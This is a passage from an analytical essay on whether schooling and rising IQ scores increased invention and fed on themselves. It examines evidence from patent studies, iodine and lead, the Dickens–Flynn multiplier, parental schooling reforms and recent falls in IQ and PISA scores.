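But years of schooling are a poor measure of what pupils learn. In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (2012), Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann used scores on international mathematics and science tests instead, and found that the economies of countries whose pupils scored higher grew much faster. Once they allowed for test scores, years of schooling added little to their explanation of growth.

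Economic growth could raise test scores rather than the other way round, since a growing economy can pay for better teachers and gives pupils a reason to study. Hanushek and Woessmann tried several ways of ruling this out. They used early test scores to predict later growth, and they compared immigrants to the United States who had gone to school in their home countries with immigrants from the same countries who had gone to American schools. Immigrants schooled in a high-scoring country earned more, but those who had left it before starting school did not. Growth in the home country can't easily explain this difference in American earnings.

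The immigrant comparison is good evidence that better schools make workers more productive, but it is not evidence about invention, because most of the immigrants were presumably not inventors. Hanushek and Woessmann also found that the share of top-scoring pupils had a larger effect in poorer countries, as one would expect if highly skilled people help a country adopt technology from abroad. Too few countries have good test data to rule out other explanations, especially since several of the highest scorers were East Asian countries that grew exceptionally fast.

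### Which schooling, and for whom

Patenting rises steeply with technical training among Finns. Toivanen and Väänänen compared people who had each kind of qualification to those who had only a general education, adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

| Highest qualification | Extra American patents per 1,000 people, 1988–1996 |
|---|---|
| Engineering, shortest course after secondary school | 6 |
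| Engineering, bachelor's | 26 |
| Engineering, master's | 93 |
| Engineering, doctorate | 291 |
| Natural sciences, master's | 43 |
| Natural sciences, doctorate | 145 |
| Humanities or business, any level | slightly below 0 |

Some of this steep rise comes from selection, because abler and more ambitious people stay at university longer. But together with the evidence from the new universities, the rise supports the view that advanced technical training raises invention in some settings, while basic schooling mostly helps people use existing technology. The American counties are an exception, since engineering colleges did hardly better there than classics colleges. The Italian case shows that the job market can easily cancel the effect of technical training.

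Most of the nine years that Americans added to their schooling in the twentieth century were in primary and secondary school. If those years mainly spread existing technology, the rise in average schooling greatly overstates how much better Americans became at inventing, and the century was a weaker test of Good's idea than it appears from the schooling figures.

Degrees also seem to have raised invention mainly by turning people into inventors. Fewer than 2 in 1,000 working-age Finns received an American patent in those nine years, so a programme that puts more people into engineering jobs can raise patenting a lot without making any existing inventor better. In Jones's model, this would be an increase in the number of researchers rather than in their ability. The Italian study is one of the few that examined people who would have invented anyway, but most of its estimates of patents per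 inventor are too imprecise to use. It does show that education changed what people invented. Relative to academic students, industrial students who left school between 1965 and 1968 and became inventors were 26 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to patent in chemistry, medicine or computing.

Who gets the chance to study also seems to matter. In Finland, people who studied engineering because a university was nearby appear to have been more inventive than the typical engineer. Toivanen and Väänänen write in their column *Does education lead to more innovation?* that the extra inventors were less likely than average to enter engineering. This is surprising given the American evidence that expanding research lowered the average ability of researchers. But distance keeps people out regardless of talent, so removing that barrier can bring in able people, whereas lowering the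 entry standard brings in weaker ones.

Sex is another barrier of this kind. Women made up 8% of the Finnish inventors, and the gap in patenting disappeared once Toivanen and Väänänen allowed for the effect of distance on who studied engineering. They conclude that Finnish women patented less because they had studied other subjects, though their estimates are uncertain.

Children may also need to meet inventors before they think of becoming one. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked patents to tax records and found that children of rich parents were far more likely to become inventors than children of poorer parents. The gap remained among children with similar maths scores. Those who grew up among inventors in a particular field were more likely to patent in that field, and girls were more likely to do so if those inventors included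 women.

These details make it harder to attribute the result to good schools or rich neighbourhoods, which would presumably raise invention in every field and for both sexes. Some children may simply have taken jobs in a local industry, though, and would have invented something else if they had grown up elsewhere. In Finland, much of richer children's advantage in invention seems to come from their parents' education. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues report in *Parental Education and Invention* that the link between parents' income and children's inventions shrinks greatly after accounting for the parents' education.

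If exposure matters this much, extra years of school for everyone would leave a lot of talent unused. A country could become more inventive without anyone becoming more intelligent if it taught technical subjects to able people who now never consider them. But this gain would end once every able child had the chance to learn those subjects.

### Gains in one place and losses in another

Nearly all these studies compare people or places with one another, so a transfer of invention can look like an increase. If 40 inventors move from a big city to a college town and go on working as before, the town's patents rise but the country's total stays the same. Andrews estimated in his draft that almost three quarters of the patents in college counties came from people who had moved there. To see whether colleges had drawn inventors away from neighbouring counties, he compared college counties with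 nearby and distant runners-up. If they had, the gap in patents should have been especially wide with nearby runners-up, but it was almost zero there and large only with distant ones. This suggests that colleges helped their neighbours, or at least did not harm them, but the inventors could still have come from cities much further away.

Finland's 20% has a similar problem. If a Finnish company patents a component a month before a Swedish rival would have, Finland gains a patent and Sweden loses one, but the world gets the component either way. Toivanen and Väänänen also point out that some of the new engineers might have contributed more to the economy in another career, even if they had patented less.

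Comparisons between countries can also underestimate how much schooling adds to invention, because new ideas spread across borders. If Finnish engineers improved a radio that Swedes then copied, Sweden gained from Finnish schooling. The gain would appear in both countries, so a comparison between them would find no difference. The more freely knowledge spreads, the more of the gain these comparisons miss, and the worldwide benefit of training inventors could be much larger than any local study can detect.

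Patent counts are also an imprecise measure of progress. Even if the new universities raised Finnish patenting by a fifth, technology may not have advanced a fifth faster, because many patents protect trivial improvements and a few protect very important ones. To estimate the effect on progress, researchers would need whole countries to have expanded advanced technical training at different times, and would have to measure technology across the world rather than within each country. Most rich countries expanded their universities in the same few decades, so researchers have no clean comparison.

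## Whether the gains fed on themselves, and why they stopped

Longer schooling and higher test scores may have made people somewhat better at inventing things. In an intelligence explosion, each gain in ability would also have to cause further gains. Part of the century's rise clearly came from outside causes, such as better food and laws that kept children in school. Feedback from abler parents, teachers and inventors may have added to it. Researchers have measured parts of both the outside causes and the feedback. The recent fall in scores offers another check, because strong feedback would have kept scores rising for some time after the outside causes stopped.

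### What raised the scores

Iodine is the clearest case. A fetus needs iodine for its brain to develop normally, and the soil in parts of the United States contains very little. Salt companies began adding it to table salt in 1924. In 2017 the economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil used records of Second World War recruits to compare American men born shortly before and after 1924. They had no individual test scores, so they looked at which men the army sent to its air forces, since those men tended to have higher scores. In areas that had been short of iodine, men born after 1924 were more likely to be sent there.

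From this they estimated that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population and by about 3.5 points in the country as a whole. These figures are rough because the scores were inferred from postings, but 3.5 points is about as much as the Flynn effect adds in a decade, and it came from one cheap additive. This gain could happen only once, because a person who already gets enough iodine gains nothing from more.

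In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that childhood exposure to lead, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of the average American alive in 2015 by about 2.6 points, and that of people born in the late 1960s by nearly 6. Exposure was growing during the middle decades of the century, when scores were rising quickly, so falling exposure can't explain that part of the rise. Other causes must have been strong enough to outweigh the damage. Taking lead out of petrol later reversed harm done by an earlier invention.

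The role of food is harder to assess. Pietschnig and Voracek suggest that hunger and stress slowed the gains during the Second World War, though they did not test this. Zena Stein and colleagues reported in 1972 that Dutch men whose mothers had lived through the famine of 1944–45 while pregnant did as well as others on the army's tests at 19. A few months of severe hunger before birth apparently did not lower their scores, but years of poor food in childhood might still do so.

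Schooling probably contributed most, though by an uncertain amount. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled 142 estimates covering more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raises IQ by between 1 and 5 points. The gain was about 1.2 points in studies that adjusted for an earlier test score, about 2.1 in studies of changes in school-leaving laws, and about 5.2 in comparisons of children born just before and just after a school's age cut-off.

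School-leaving laws are the closest match to what happened over the century. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz estimate that Americans born in the 1970s had six to seven more years of schooling than those born in the 1870s, a smaller rise than the nine years in Jones's accounting. At 2.1 points a year, six to seven years would add about 14 points. That is probably too high, because the studies mostly measured the effect of an extra year or two of school in the teens, and each further year may add less. Pietschnig and Voracek also point to gains in children who had not yet started school and large gains that remain after allowing for education. Schooling ought to have raised scores most on tests of school knowledge, but the gains there were smallest.

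Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway studied one such law in 2012. During the 1960s Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different municipalities. Each extra year of schooling from the reform raised men's IQ at 19 by about 3.7 points. But the reform affected only the least schooled. In *Why the Apple Doesn't Fall Far*, Black, Devereux and Salvanes (2003) report that the reform cut the share of people with fewer than nine years of schooling from 12% to under 3%, but added only about 0.16 of a year to the average schooling of the fathers they studied. At 3.7 points a year, that raises the average score by about 0.6 points, about as much as scores usually rose in a few years.

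Extra schooling may also raise specific skills more than general ability, or *g*. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined Scots who had taken the same test at 11 and at 70, and the pattern of scores fitted gains in specific skills better than a gain in *g*.

| Cause | Estimated effect on IQ scores | When the gains end |
|---|---|---|
| Iodised salt | 15 points in the most deficient quarter of Americans, 3.5 on average | once everyone gets enough iodine |
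| Removing lead | nearly 6 points for Americans born in the late 1960s | once exposure is close to zero |
| Better food and less disease | uncertain | once children are well fed and healthy |
| More years of school | 1 to 5 points a year | once almost everyone studies into adulthood |
| More abstract work, leisure and conversation | unknown | no obvious limit |

The last row matters most for an explosion, because a society in which more people reason abstractly might keep demanding still more abstract reasoning. The other causes are repairs or extensions with a natural end.

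### The Dickens–Flynn multiplier

Dickens and Flynn (2001), in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, built a model of this kind of feedback to explain how IQ could rise quickly when twin studies seemed to show that environment has little effect. Identical twins who grow up apart end up with very similar IQs, and psychologists had concluded from such studies that genes account for about 75% of the differences between adults. If environment accounts for the other 25%, one standard deviation of better environment adds half a standard deviation of IQ, or 7.5 points. A gain of 20 points in a generation would then require the average environment to improve by 2.7 standard deviations, making it better than 99.6% of the previous generation's environments, and nobody thinks conditions changed that much.

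Flynn and Dickens (2001) explain their answer using basketball. A child whose genes make him slightly taller and quicker enjoys the game more, plays more, gets better and eventually makes the school team, where a coach improves him further. His genetic advantage has led him into an environment that increases it. A separated twin with the same genes will probably follow much the same path, so twin studies attribute the effects of practice and coaching to genes and understate the influence of the environment.

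Dickens (2008), in a talk called *What is g?*, gives the loop in two equations. Let $M_t$ be a person's measured ability at time $t$, $G$ their genetic endowment and $E_t$ their environment. Then

$$M_t = aG + bE_t, \qquad E_t = cM_{t-1} + e_t.$$

The term $cM_{t-1}$ is the part of the environment that people get because of their own earlier ability, and $e_t$ is everything that comes from outside. If the outside part stays at a constant level $e$, ability settles at

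$$M = \frac{aG + be}{1 - bc}.$$

The product $bc$ is a loop gain, and the loop multiplies the effect of any lasting cause by $1/(1-bc)$. If $bc$ is 0.6, an outside improvement that directly adds 4 points eventually adds 10. A temporary improvement never gets the full benefit. A preschool programme that added 4 points would leave 2.4 one step after it ended, 1.4 after two steps and 0.9 after three.

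Dickens and Flynn assume that the multiplier is finite. Dickens (2007) extended the model to several abilities in a draft called *What is g?*, and again assumed that the parameters gave a finite solution. He later defended this assumption with evidence from preschool programmes, which raise children's scores a good deal, though most of the gain disappears within a few years after children leave. If $bc$ were 1 or more, the gain would last or grow.

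This is good evidence about one child's loop but weaker evidence about a whole society's, because the model also has a "social multiplier" that works through other people. When a few basketball players learn to shoot with either hand, their rivals have to learn it too, and the higher average forces everyone to improve again. A preschool for 100 children does not change what the rest of society expects of them, so the fading of its gains is little evidence about this effect. Suppose society's average ability also improves each person's environment, adding 0.2 to the 0.6 of the individual loop. The multiplier for a change that affects everybody becomes $1/(1-0.8) = 5$, and an outside cause worth 4 points produces 20.

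Such feedback could explain why a modest change in living conditions produced a very large rise in scores. Flynn and Dickens suggest, very tentatively, that schooling, nutrition and disease control caused much of the rise up to about 1950. Later gains may have come from smaller families in which adults answered children's questions, jobs that required initiative, and more demanding games and conversation.

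A century is long enough to test this loop fairly well, because each round is short. People respond to their colleagues and friends within months or years, not after a whole upbringing. If a round took one year and the loop gain were 1.1, any lead would grow nearly 14,000-fold in a century. With five-year rounds, it would grow almost sevenfold. Some limit on the tests or on human brains could have halted such growth early, but a steady rise of 3 points a decade does not look like the start of such growth. The social loop almost certainly had a gain below 1.

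How far below is unclear. Critics objected in 2002 that the feedback should have spread people's scores further apart as the average rose, which did not happen. Dickens and Flynn answered that the correlation between people's ability and their environment had not grown much over time, so the spread need not have grown either. Another complaint was that nobody had shown that people's genes and environments become more closely matched with age. *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn* (2016) replies that genes explain more of the differences in IQ as people grow up, and that Arthur Jensen, the chief defender of *g*, also explained this by closer matching. This makes individual feedback plausible but does not measure the social multiplier. Sauce and Matzel, who offer a similar solution to the puzzle, warn that it is hard to specify how genes and environments work together using current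 methods.

Dickens also uses his several-ability version to answer critics who call the gains hollow. He imagines that basketball games become twice as long and teams can no longer bring back a player they have taken off. Coaches would train endurance, which would improve far more than shooting. The gains would not follow the skills' loadings on a general basketball factor, yet people would be better players, "particularly under the new rules". He shows that the same can happen with mental skills if society changes which ones it demands. On this account the gains are real, but they depend on what society demands at the time, which may differ from what research needs.

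### What parents pass on

Schooling could also feed on itself more slowly, through parents. People with more schooling have children who stay in school longer, but that could be because able parents have able children. Black and colleagues used the Norwegian reform to separate the effect of parents' schooling from that of their ability. In any given year during the 1960s, some towns required nine years of school and others seven, for reasons that apparently had nothing to do with their wealth or their residents' education. Black and colleagues recorded how long the children of those years' pupils had spent in school by 2000.

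The table shows how many extra years of schooling for the child are associated with each extra year for the parent. It covers parents with fewer than ten years of school, whom the reform affected most.

| Parent and age of child | Simple association | Effect of the reform's extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Mother, child aged 20–35 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Father, child aged 20–35 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Mother, child aged 25–35 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
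| Father, child aged 25–35 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The effects of fathers' schooling could easily be due to chance. The effects of mothers' schooling appear mainly in their sons, and Black and colleagues could not explain why. They checked whether mothers with more schooling had married better-educated men or had fewer children, and found neither.

If both parents get an extra year of school, adding their effects gives the child 0.13 to 0.16 of a year, which is the loop gain measured in years of school. Given statistical error alone, the lower figure could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.22. At a loop gain of 0.15, a permanent reform that gives every generation two extra years would eventually add 2.35 years, so nearly all the gain would come from the reform itself. If a year of school adds the same number of IQ points in each generation, the loop gain in IQ through schooling is also 0.15.

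When Black and colleagues included both parents in one comparison, each extra year of the mother's schooling was associated with 0.15 of a year more for the child, and each extra year of the father's with 0.11. Even if the whole association were causal, the loop gain would be only 0.26, and an explosion needs a gain above 1.

Other methods give different answers about which parent matters. Black and colleagues describe an American study of identical twins in which the effect of a mother's schooling vanished but the effect of a father's remained, though later work showed that the result was sensitive to how the researchers coded the data. A study of adopted children also found an effect for fathers and none for mothers. A British study of a school-leaving law found a large effect for mothers, but the law changed everywhere at once, so the researcher could not compare one place with another.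 In 2011 Helena Holmlund, Mikael Lindahl and Erik Plug applied the main methods to the same Swedish records and concluded that selection explains most of the link between parents' and children's schooling.

The Norwegian reform may understate the loop's strength, because two more years of lower secondary school are unlikely to change a household much. Black and colleagues think parents' extra higher education might have a larger effect on their children's schooling. In 2019 Tuomo Suhonen and Hannu Karhunen used the spread of universities across Finland to test this and found that parents' higher education did raise their children's schooling. But even an effect three times the Norwegian one would bring the loop gain only to about 0.45.

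The loop can also be much stronger when measured in ability than in years of school. In 2014 Petter Lundborg, Anton Nilsson and Dan-Olof Rooth studied a similar reform in Sweden and found that mothers' extra schooling raised their sons' scores on the army's tests at 18, while fathers' extra schooling had little effect. If, for illustration, a year of school raised a mother's IQ by 2 points and her son's by 1, the loop gain through mothers alone would be 0.5, even if her extra year added little to her son's time in school.

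### What comparisons between families leave out

Comparisons between families miss any effect that reaches all children alike. In Norway, children whose parents had nine years of school had the same teachers, doctors and television as children whose parents had seven. If better schooling of the parents' generation produced better teachers, both groups of children benefited, and the difference between them would not show the gain.

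In 2019 Eric Hanushek, Marc Piopiunik and Simon Wiederhold estimated teachers' effect on pupils by matching pupils' results to the average literacy and numeracy of teachers in their country. They compared the same pupils' performance in mathematics and reading, which rules out many differences between countries. Where teachers were one standard deviation more skilled, pupils scored 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations higher. So if the whole population's ability rose by 10 IQ points and teachers' ability rose with it, pupils would gain 1 to 1.5 points. Adding this 0.10 to 0.15 to the 0.15 from parents gives a loop gain of roughly 0.3. The sum is crude, because it mixes school years with test scores and short-run effects with lasting ones.

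The largest gap in this estimate is invention. Iodised salt, vaccines and better baby food all came from research, so part of what looks like an outside influence on one generation was the previous generation's work. Inventions would have to add another 0.7 to bring the total loop gain to 1. That means a generation whose IQ was 10 points higher than its parents' would have to use that extra ability to make discoveries that raise its children's IQ by 7 points.

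There is no sign of an effect that large. The biggest gain anyone has traced to one invention is the 3.5 points from iodised salt, and that came early. The physician David Marine and his colleague O. P. Kimball began treating schoolgirls in Akron, Ohio, in 1917, before most of the century's rise in scores, and showed that iodine prevents goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland. Later and presumably abler generations of researchers have found nothing comparable for children who are already healthy, though they have put little effort into looking, since medicine mostly tries to cure illness.

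### Where scores stalled and fell

Gains on tests of knowledge were the first to stall. In Pietschnig and Voracek's data, crystallised scores rose by 0.30 points a year from 1962 to 1987 and by 0.04 points a year from 1987 to 2011. Fluid scores kept rising, but the pace halved after 1985, from 0.43 points a year to 0.22.

Norway has the best evidence of an actual fall. In 2018 Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg examined the conscription test scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose by about 0.2 points per birth year until 1975, then fell by about 0.3 points per birth year.

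Two popular explanations for the fall were that less intelligent parents were having more children, and immigration. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested these by comparing brothers, who have the same parents. If either explanation were right, the average would fall while brothers born in different years scored about the same. Instead, scores among brothers rose and then fell at much the same rates as in the whole country. Younger brothers tend to score slightly lower than older ones, but that can't produce a rise before 1975 and a fall afterwards. Something in the boys' surroundings, or in how the test related to those surroundings, must have changed.

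In the same year Flynn and the psychologist Michael Shayer surveyed other countries. They found that IQ scores in the Nordic countries had been falling since about 1995, at a rate that would add up to nearly 7 points over 30 years. But American children kept gaining 0.3 points a year until 2014, and South Koreans were gaining at twice that rate. In Britain, the number of children with high scores on tests of physical concepts had fallen sharply.

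American gains may since have ended too. In a 2023 paper, Elizabeth Dworak, William Revelle and David Condon analysed online tests that 394,378 American adults took between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on matrices, letter and number series, and verbal reasoning, but rose on mental rotation of objects. The participants were volunteers who found the website, so a change in who visited it or how hard they tried could produce the same pattern. The newest Wechsler test, whose publisher collected its norms from a representative sample, also shows a much smaller gain over its predecessor than the usual 3 points a decade.

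Scores fell among the German students whom Oberleiter and colleagues compared but were still rising in the Austrian samples up to 2018.

A slowdown in scores is better evidence about loop gain than the rise that came before. Suppose that outside conditions lift scores by 5 points in one generation, 10 in the next, and 15 in the third and every later one. The table shows how far each generation's scores rise above its parents' scores.

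| Loop gain | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 8 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9.5 | 13.6 | 12.2 | 11.0 |

After conditions stop improving, the rise nearly stops within one generation if the loop gain is 0.3, but continues at almost the same pace if it is 0.9. For the fourth generation to score the same as the third, conditions would have to worsen by the equivalent of 2 points at a gain of 0.3, and about 12 points at 0.9, which would undo most of the earlier improvement. Norway went from steady gains to losses in less than a generation, without famine, war or a collapse of its schools, so a low loop gain is much more likely.

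### What school and adult tests add

School test scores have fallen more widely than IQ scores. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs PISA, which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The 2025 round covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. Average reading and mathematics scores in OECD countries were the lowest ever. Between 2015 and 2025 they fell by 28 points in reading, about a year and a half of learning, and by 22 in mathematics. Scores in countries outside the OECD fell less, by 16 points in reading and 8 in mathematics.

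PISA's original scale had a standard deviation of 100, so 28 points would be about 4 points on an IQ scale. Reading scores have therefore fallen about as fast as IQ scores once rose. But PISA tests what schools teach, and pupils can read worse than pupils did ten years ago without reasoning any worse.

According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, reading scores peaked around 2012, so the fall began well before the pandemic closed schools. Between 2022 and 2025 the average score fell another 14 points in reading and 9 in mathematics, while science did not change. DW's *PISA test reveals alarming drop in reading and math skills* (2026) reports that Germany's students did worse than ever. In the United States, reading fell while mathematics and science were flat, but Chalkbeat (2026) warns that problems with the American sample make those results unusually uncertain.

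Students from well-off, well-educated families lost the most. From 2022 to 2025, their reading scores fell by 20 points, compared with 4 for disadvantaged students. Their mathematics scores fell by 14 points, while the change among disadvantaged students was not statistically significant. Advantaged students still score far higher, but if their families' advantages compounded from one generation to the next, they should have been the last to lose ground. However, three years is a short period, and whatever caused the decline may have affected advantaged students more.

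The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, published in December 2024, tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. Over the previous decade, literacy had improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark and had stagnated or declined in the rest. Numeracy had improved in eight countries. Pietschnig and Voracek mention Finland and Denmark as countries where IQ scores had begun to fall. A country's scores on an army IQ test can fall while its adults' literacy improves, because the survey covers all ages from 16 to 65, and its average rises when better-schooled young people replace less-schooled people who pass 65.

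### Explanations for the stall and the fall

Saturation is the simplest explanation for the stall. Once nearly every child gets enough iodine, food and schooling, these improvements can't raise scores much further. Countries that started later should still be catching up, as South Korea was. Science scores in PISA also rose between 2015 and 2025 in Türkiye, Georgia, Thailand and several other middle-income countries. Saturation can't explain a fall, because children who are as well fed and as well schooled as their parents should score the same. If saturation explains the stall, the gains came mostly from outside causes and the feedback loop behind them was weak, which supports the sceptical argument. But it also means that the century's gains are mostly evidence about removing handicaps, and much weaker evidence about what happens when healthy, well-schooled people try to go further.

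If the tests went out of date, part of the fall in scores was not a loss of ability. The Norwegian army's old word lists and arithmetic problems are evidence of this, and it probably explains a large part of the fall in Norway. This explanation weakens the sceptic's case and the critic's equally, because young people would look less able than they are on a test that no longer suits them, and more able on one they had learnt to suit. Outdated tests can't explain the whole fall, because the German students' scores fell on a test that measured both groups in the same way.

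Schools may also have changed what they teach, or taught it less well. Norwegian schools moved away from hand calculation, and PISA scores fell in the subjects that schools teach most directly. The timing fits only partly, since the Norwegian decline began with men born around 1975, who finished school long before PISA scores dropped. Where this explanation holds, adults with more education than any before them ran schools that taught their children less. A sceptic of an intelligence explosion can take this as evidence that abler improvers do not automatically produce abler successors. Someone who expects high returns can reply that societies were not trying very hard to raise ability, so the weak feedback reflects how they used their ability rather than the limit of what it could achieve.

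Media use fits the Norwegian timing better if it includes television, which came before smartphones. In 2019 Øystein Hernæs, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed compared Norwegian areas that got cable television earlier in the 1980s with areas that got it later. Boys with longer access scored lower on the army's test at 18 and were less likely to finish upper secondary school. The researchers attribute this mainly to less reading.

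Newer evidence is suggestive but weaker. The OECD reports that "hasty reading", in which students answer quickly and wrongly, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. It also reports that 28% of students say devices distract their classmates in most or every science lesson, and those students score lower. But classrooms with more distraction may also have other problems, and hasty answers may mean students care less about a test that does not count toward their grades. Students who do not use AI to draft their assignments score higher than those who do, but AI chatbots became common only after 2022, a decade after reading scores peaked.

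If media use did cause part of the fall, invention sometimes has a negative feedback effect on ability. The engineers who made television cheap and phones addictive were products of the century's schooling, and their work may have made the next generation slightly worse at reading and reasoning. Leaded petrol did similar harm on a larger scale. Invention's contribution to the loop gain is therefore the sum of its helpful and harmful effects, and nobody has worked out whether that sum is positive for the last 50 years.
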